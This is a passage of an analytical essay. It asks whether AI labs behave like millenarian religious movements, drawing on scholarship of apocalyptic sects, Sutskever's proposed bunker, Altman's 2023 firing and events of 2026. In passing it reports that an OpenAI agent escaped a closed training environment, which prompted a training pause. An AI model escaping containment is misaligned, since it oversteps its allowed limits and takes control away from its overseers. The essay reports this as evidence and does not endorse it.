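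Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has tried to distance himself from this kind of talk. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) rejects the prophetic style in which some people in the field discuss the future, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) objects to quasi-religious thinking about the dangers. According to the BBC, he also prefers the plainer term "powerful AI" to AGI. But Farrell notes that he still predicts a "country of geniuses in a data center" that will soon cure most forms of cancer and double the human lifespan. Amodei evidently does not want to be seen as a prophet, or to see himself as one, but that is poor evidence of what his employees believe.

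### Money, rivalry and belief

On the commercial reading, money, status and competition are enough to explain the labs' conduct, without faith. Vince Lynch, who runs the AI company IV.AI, told the BBC that talk of AGI is "great marketing", since people want to give money to whoever is building the smartest thing that has ever existed. Hao argues that stories of doom can help the companies too, by making AI seem all-powerful and so giving them a reason to keep tight control of it.

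Hao's account of OpenAI's origins supports much of this reading. She told Big Think that she once thought the company had started with good intentions and later gone astray, but now thinks its founders had an "egotistical motive" from the beginning. In her view, Altman and his co-founder Elon Musk disliked Google's dominance of AI, wanted to dominate it themselves, and came up with a good story about why this was morally right. She finds it logical that they soon moved away from the nonprofit structure once it got in their way. Farrell instead describes the founding as the work of rationalists and longtermists who believed the singularity was near and persuaded rich people to act. The two accounts may describe different people in the same organisation.

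The commercial reading explains the staff less well than the founders. A founder whose next round of funding depends on a belief has an obvious reason not to question it. Farrell thinks ordinary engineers and writers face less of that temptation, and that the great majority are probably no more hypocritical than anyone else. Equity and high salaries give them some stake in the belief too, but money does not easily explain the trembling voices that Hao heard.

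Hao answers that sincere belief and commercial use coexist. Farrell mentions historical examples such as John Dee, the Elizabethan wizard who tried to talk to angels while planning to extend British power across the Atlantic and enrich himself. He also recalls Max Weber's argument that Calvinists worked and saved so hard partly because they feared damnation, and so helped accumulate the capital on which the modern economy grew. Farrell suggests that the dream of AGI may similarly have led people to pay for models that would otherwise have looked too speculative and expensive, though he leaves open whether it did.

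This makes it especially hard to tell whether Altman is a believer, a question Hao left open. A sincere believer and a cynic in his position would both raise as much money as possible, hire people who shared the mission and try to beat Google.

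## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Whether AI labs are a millenarian movement depends partly on what the term means. The historian Norman Cohn wrote the best-known definition after studying revolutionary sects in medieval Europe. The encyclopedia article *New Religious Movements* quotes him as saying that such movements expect a salvation that is collective, terrestrial, imminent, total and miraculous.

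### Cohn's five features

By "collective" Cohn meant that the faithful enjoy salvation as a group. OpenAI's promise is broader, because it says AGI should benefit all of humanity, not only believers. Thelot objects that the futurists' models of salvation are "not collective but selective", since only people with access to the technology will be saved. But selective salvation is close to what Cohn meant. According to CDAMM, a dictionary of apocalyptic and millenarian movements, early scholars typically used "collective" for the survival and vindication of a select group. Sutskever's bunker, with its places for core scientists, therefore fits Cohn's sense of "collective" better than OpenAI's official mission does.

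Salvation is terrestrial if it happens on earth instead of in heaven. An AI ending poverty and disease would qualify. Uploaded minds spreading across the universe are harder to classify, but the classification matters little because the religion scholar Catherine Wessinger revised Cohn's definition to include heavenly salvation. Without that change, the definition would exclude groups like Heaven's Gate, whose members killed themselves in 1997 to reach a "mother ship" and never expected anything good on earth.

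"Imminent" means both soon and sudden. According to Hao, Sutskever believed AGI was close, and anyone who wants a bunker ready before AGI is released presumably expects a sudden change.

In Cohn's account, a total salvation brings perfection rather than mere improvement. The boomer who told Hao that "everything becomes perfect" after AGI fits this almost exactly. Amodei's predictions of doubled lifespans and rare cancer deaths fit less well, because people would still die. By 2025, Altman had moved further from the idea of perfection. In *OpenAI #12*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Altman was now predicting that AGI would arrive and people's lives would not change much.

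The last feature, "miraculous", is the hardest to apply to AI labs. Cohn required that supernatural agencies bring about the salvation or at least help. Engineers at the labs do not expect such help, so the labs do not meet his requirement. Wessinger required only that the agencies be superhuman. Scholars had found that many newer groups expect to be saved, in accordance with natural laws, by extraterrestrials who fill the role once given to God and the angels. A superintelligence would be superhuman by definition, so the labs meet this broader requirement.

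They meet the criteria only technically, though. UFO religions teach that aliens already exist and contact chosen people, whose word everyone else must take. People don't need a prophet to find out whether a superintelligence exists. Scholars of religion also use "charisma" to mean a leader's believed access to revelation from an unseen source. Colleagues thought Sutskever had begun to behave like a spiritual leader, but none reported that he claimed a revelation. His authority came from AlexNet and the GPT models, which anyone could test.

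Cohn extended his argument beyond people who believed in miracles. According to CDAMM's entry on him, he saw the medieval pattern again in Nazism and Soviet communism, including a chosen group destined to triumph and a refusal to accept the limits of human nature. That refusal describes transhumanists well. But a definition loose enough to include Stalinism can show only that some people at a company have a particular kind of hope, not that the company is a religion.

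Wessinger (1997), in *Millennialism With and Without Mayhem*, divided that hope into two types. Catastrophic millennialists think the world is too corrupt to save and expect a violent transition to a new one. Progressive millennialists think people can bring about salvation by working in harmony with a divine or superhuman plan. Boomers resemble the progressive type, although they have no such plan unless Kurzweil's idea of inevitable exponential progress counts as one.

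Doomers fit what scholars call avertive apocalypticism better than catastrophic millennialism. In avertive apocalypticism, a prophet warns of a catastrophe that people can still prevent by changing their ways. Millennialism requires salvation, but Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone and save no one. He does differ from most avertive prophets in asking for a law, since they usually ask for prayer and moral reform.

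Believers in apocalyptic movements often move between hope and dread, which makes Sutskever's mixture of the two less odd. The Holy Order of MANS, which began among Californian hippies in the 1960s, expected a peaceful New Age but grew more pessimistic after it met opposition.

### The shelters in Montana

A real sect's shelter better illustrates religious commitment to a bunker. On the night of 15 March 1990, leaders of the Church Universal and Triumphant phoned members around Paradise Valley, Montana, and told them to be underground within three hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Sect Orders Members Into Bomb Shelters* (1990) reported that thousands of people went into about 45 newly built shelters. The main one held 750 people and the others between 6 and 125, and everyone came out the next morning.

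The church's leader, Elizabeth Clare Prophet, had warned that March and April would be dangerous and that the Soviet Union might launch a nuclear attack. Members had been closing bank accounts and selling their belongings. If Prophet announced that an attack was inevitable, about 2,500 of them were supposed to stay underground for seven months to seven years, the Los Angeles Times reported later that month.

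A church spokesman called the night a surprise drill. CBS News' *Ready For Armageddon, Church Goes Retail* says members entered the shelters "to await the end", and in it Prophet's daughter Erin recalls that her mother had predicted Soviet missiles were on the way. The two accounts are compatible, since a leader who expects missiles has good reason to hold a drill. Erin Prophet also uses the word "drills" in her 2021 CDAMM entry on the church.

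No missiles came, and the church lost about a third of its members. Those who stayed either gave the prophecies a spiritual meaning or concluded that their prayers had prevented the war. Prophet never admitted failure and extended the period of danger to 2012. The shelters had cost an estimated $20 million. Courts had also convicted her husband and another member over the purchase of weapons to defend the group. Nearly two decades later the church still kept the main shelter stocked, and its co-president called it "an insurance policy".

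These shelters are a problem for the security reading because they show that a worldly reason for building a bunker doesn't rule out a religious one. Nuclear war was a real danger in the 1980s, and many people who followed no religious leader feared it too. The Montana shelters were religious because Prophet claimed to receive messages from "ascended masters", including Jesus, and thousands of people believed her enough to rearrange their lives.

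Hao's passage describes nothing comparable, such as employees selling their houses or moving away. One new researcher had not heard of the bunker, and Sutskever told the group that going in was optional. He also tied the bunker to the release of AGI, which has no agreed date, so the plan could not fail publicly as Prophet's prediction did.

Sutskever's idea was more exclusive than the church's, however, because his bunker was for the scientists, while Prophet urged everyone to build shelters, whether or not they followed her. The scientists were also trying to bring about the event they would be sheltering from, whereas Prophet's followers held long prayer vigils to stop the war.

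### Governments and a firebomb

If Sutskever was afraid of governments, the events of 2026 partly justify his fear. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department lifted the ban less than three weeks after imposing it. Lawfare called the ban the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

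The government remained interested after the ban ended. The Center for American Progress argues that the episode turned a supposedly voluntary testing framework into de facto licensing. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration still had not published that framework in October.

But Hao's paraphrase was about governments that wanted AGI for themselves, and the stated reason for the ban was different. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Anthropic saying the government believed it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that models already on the market carried the same risks. Officials were trying to control who used the technology, and they did it by letter, so a bunker would not have helped. The ban on foreign employees came closest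 to threatening the scientists, but it threatened their access to the models, not their safety.

The April firebombing of Altman's gate, in which nobody was hurt, is better evidence of physical danger. Religion News Service reported that police arrested the suspect outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to kill everyone inside, and that prosecutors charged him with 13 felonies, including attempted murder. So it was not absurd for someone at OpenAI to worry about the staff's safety in 2023. But the suspect reportedly feared that AI would wipe out humanity, whereas the governments in Hao's passage wanted to possess the technology. Guards and a strong gate would also protect better against such an attack than a shelter for use after AGI.

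The attack does not support the religious reading either. Mobs killed Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, and beat the early Shakers, but people also attack politicians and executives whom nobody regards as prophets.

### Progress and forecasts

Hao's claim that no scientific evidence supported AGI was open to dispute in May 2025 and is harder to defend now. The Center for American Progress describes an April 2026 announcement that Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was so capable at cybersecurity work that it posed a hacking risk. Breaking into computer systems takes skill, so this is evidence that AI is getting better at some of what AGI would have to do. But cybersecurity is only one field, and AGI would have to match people in most fields.

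Progress of this kind makes it more plausible that people can build AGI. It doesn't explain how AGI would feed the hungry, which the boomer could not tell Hao, because that depends on who owns the technology and what they do with it. It also doesn't show that AI will kill everyone. The behaviour of AI systems is more relevant to that question than their abilities, and some of it is worrying. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that an OpenAI agent escaped from a closed training environment, but this falls far short of showing that AI will cause human extinction.

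Some expectations of AGI include a date that outsiders can check. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI planned to build it within Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. A deadline like that partly addresses Heaven's complaint that no one can ever say AGI has failed to arrive, although OpenAI could still dispute what counts as AGI.

However, the date people predict doesn't show why they believe in it. The employees whose conviction Hao saw strengthen after GPT-5 may have had good evidence from inside the company, or they may have been reassuring one another. Later progress suggests they were right to expect more from AI, but it doesn't show which of these was the reason.

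### When prophecies fail

Critics of AI forecasts can draw on a famous theory about how believers respond when a prophecy fails. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. When neither came, she said she had received a message that the flood was called off because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, the followers then believed more firmly than before and began seeking converts, which they had previously avoided. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people feel discomfort when a belief clashes with the facts and look for ways to reduce it.

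*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) draws on newly unsealed archives and argues that the story is largely false. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had sent out two press releases months before the predicted flood, and lost his job at a university health centre after trying to convert student patients. After the flood failed to come, Martin recanted and the group dissolved. The researchers had also interfered with the group. They invented psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climactic events.

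Other researchers had mostly not found the pattern in other groups. A Pentecostal group did not seek converts after the apocalypse it expected did not happen, a Baha'i group shrank and lost enthusiasm, and two studies found that failed predictions reduced recruitment among Jehovah's Witnesses. Kelly thinks scholars have overestimated how often groups survive such failures, because surviving groups are easier to study than those that have disappeared.

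The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after 1954, and that flaws in one study weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly supposes. Martin later called herself Sister Thedra and claimed to channel Jesus and extraterrestrials. Kelly replies that only belief in the failed prophecy itself should count. Gulyas and Kelly can both be right, since Martin stopped believing in the flood prophecy but still believed in extraterrestrials.

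Something similar could happen with AGI. Someone who expected it by 2027 might drop the date but keep the belief. That could be an excuse or a sensible revision, and to tell which, it would help to know what they had said beforehand would change their mind. If no catastrophe comes, doomers can say that safety work prevented it, much as Prophet's followers credited their prayers. Y2K engineers said the same about their repairs, but anyone could inspect the old code to see whether it would have failed. Safety researchers will need similar evidence. Still, critics can no longer cite Martin's group as proof that AI believers would cling to their predictions whatever happened.

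### Altman's firing and return

How people act under pressure should reveal more than what they say, and OpenAI's greatest crisis came a few months after the bunker remark. In November 2023, Sutskever and three other board members fired Altman. Hao's Atlantic article, which Slashdot quotes, reports that Sutskever had told board members he did not think Altman was the right person to have "the finger on the button for AGI". He thought Altman was slowing the research and undermining decisions about safety.

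Keach Hagey's reporting in the Wall Street Journal, as Mowshowitz summarises it, suggests that the complaints behind Altman's firing were more ordinary than a religious dispute over leadership. Sutskever had collected dozens of examples of what he considered Altman's dishonesty, many of them in screenshots from Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer. Altman had reportedly promised both Sutskever and another scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct research. He had also reportedly told Sutskever that one board member wanted another to leave, though she had not said so. A board at any company might dismiss a chief executive over conduct like this. Mowshowitz had argued since 2023 that the firing was not a plot by people worried about AI safety, so he had a reason to welcome Hagey's account, but the complaints are specific and don't depend on anyone's beliefs about AGI.

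The employees then backed Altman. Some feared losing the chance to sell millions of dollars' worth of shares, and the board never clearly explained why it had acted. Faced with OpenAI's possible collapse, Sutskever pleaded with the other directors to reconsider, and Altman returned.

The commercial reading explains the shares most easily. A believer could also have backed Altman as the person most likely to deliver AGI, and Sutskever could have given way to save the company he expected to build it. Still, when employees had to choose, they backed Altman, the chief executive who could keep the company together and raise money, over Sutskever, who had led them in chanting "Feel the AGI". That choice is hard to reconcile with the idea of OpenAI as a sect with Sutskever as its prophet.

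### A pause and a proposed limit

By 2025, Mowshowitz wrote, OpenAI had stopped mentioning the worst dangers in its public statements, which hardly even "feel the AGI". In late 2026 OpenAI was talking about those dangers again and had acted on some of them.

In September, after the agent's escape, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models. A doomer would want to stop work then, but so might a firm with no view about the end of the world, because an agent its makers cannot contain is a poor product and a legal risk, especially three months after the government had forced a rival's models off the market.

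On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. Someone who feared a catastrophe and thought people could still avert it could sincerely write that, but a boomer who thought AGI was inevitable and certain to bring paradise could not.

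An executive who wanted competitors to slow down could also endorse the proposal. OpenAI argues that cautious labs will fall behind without shared rules, which is a real problem but also a convenient argument for a cautious lab. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI has so far given up nothing by endorsing it. The September pause is stronger evidence of sincere concern, because OpenAI stopped work while its rivals could continue. The company says this came "at a real competitive cost", though it has an interest in saying so.
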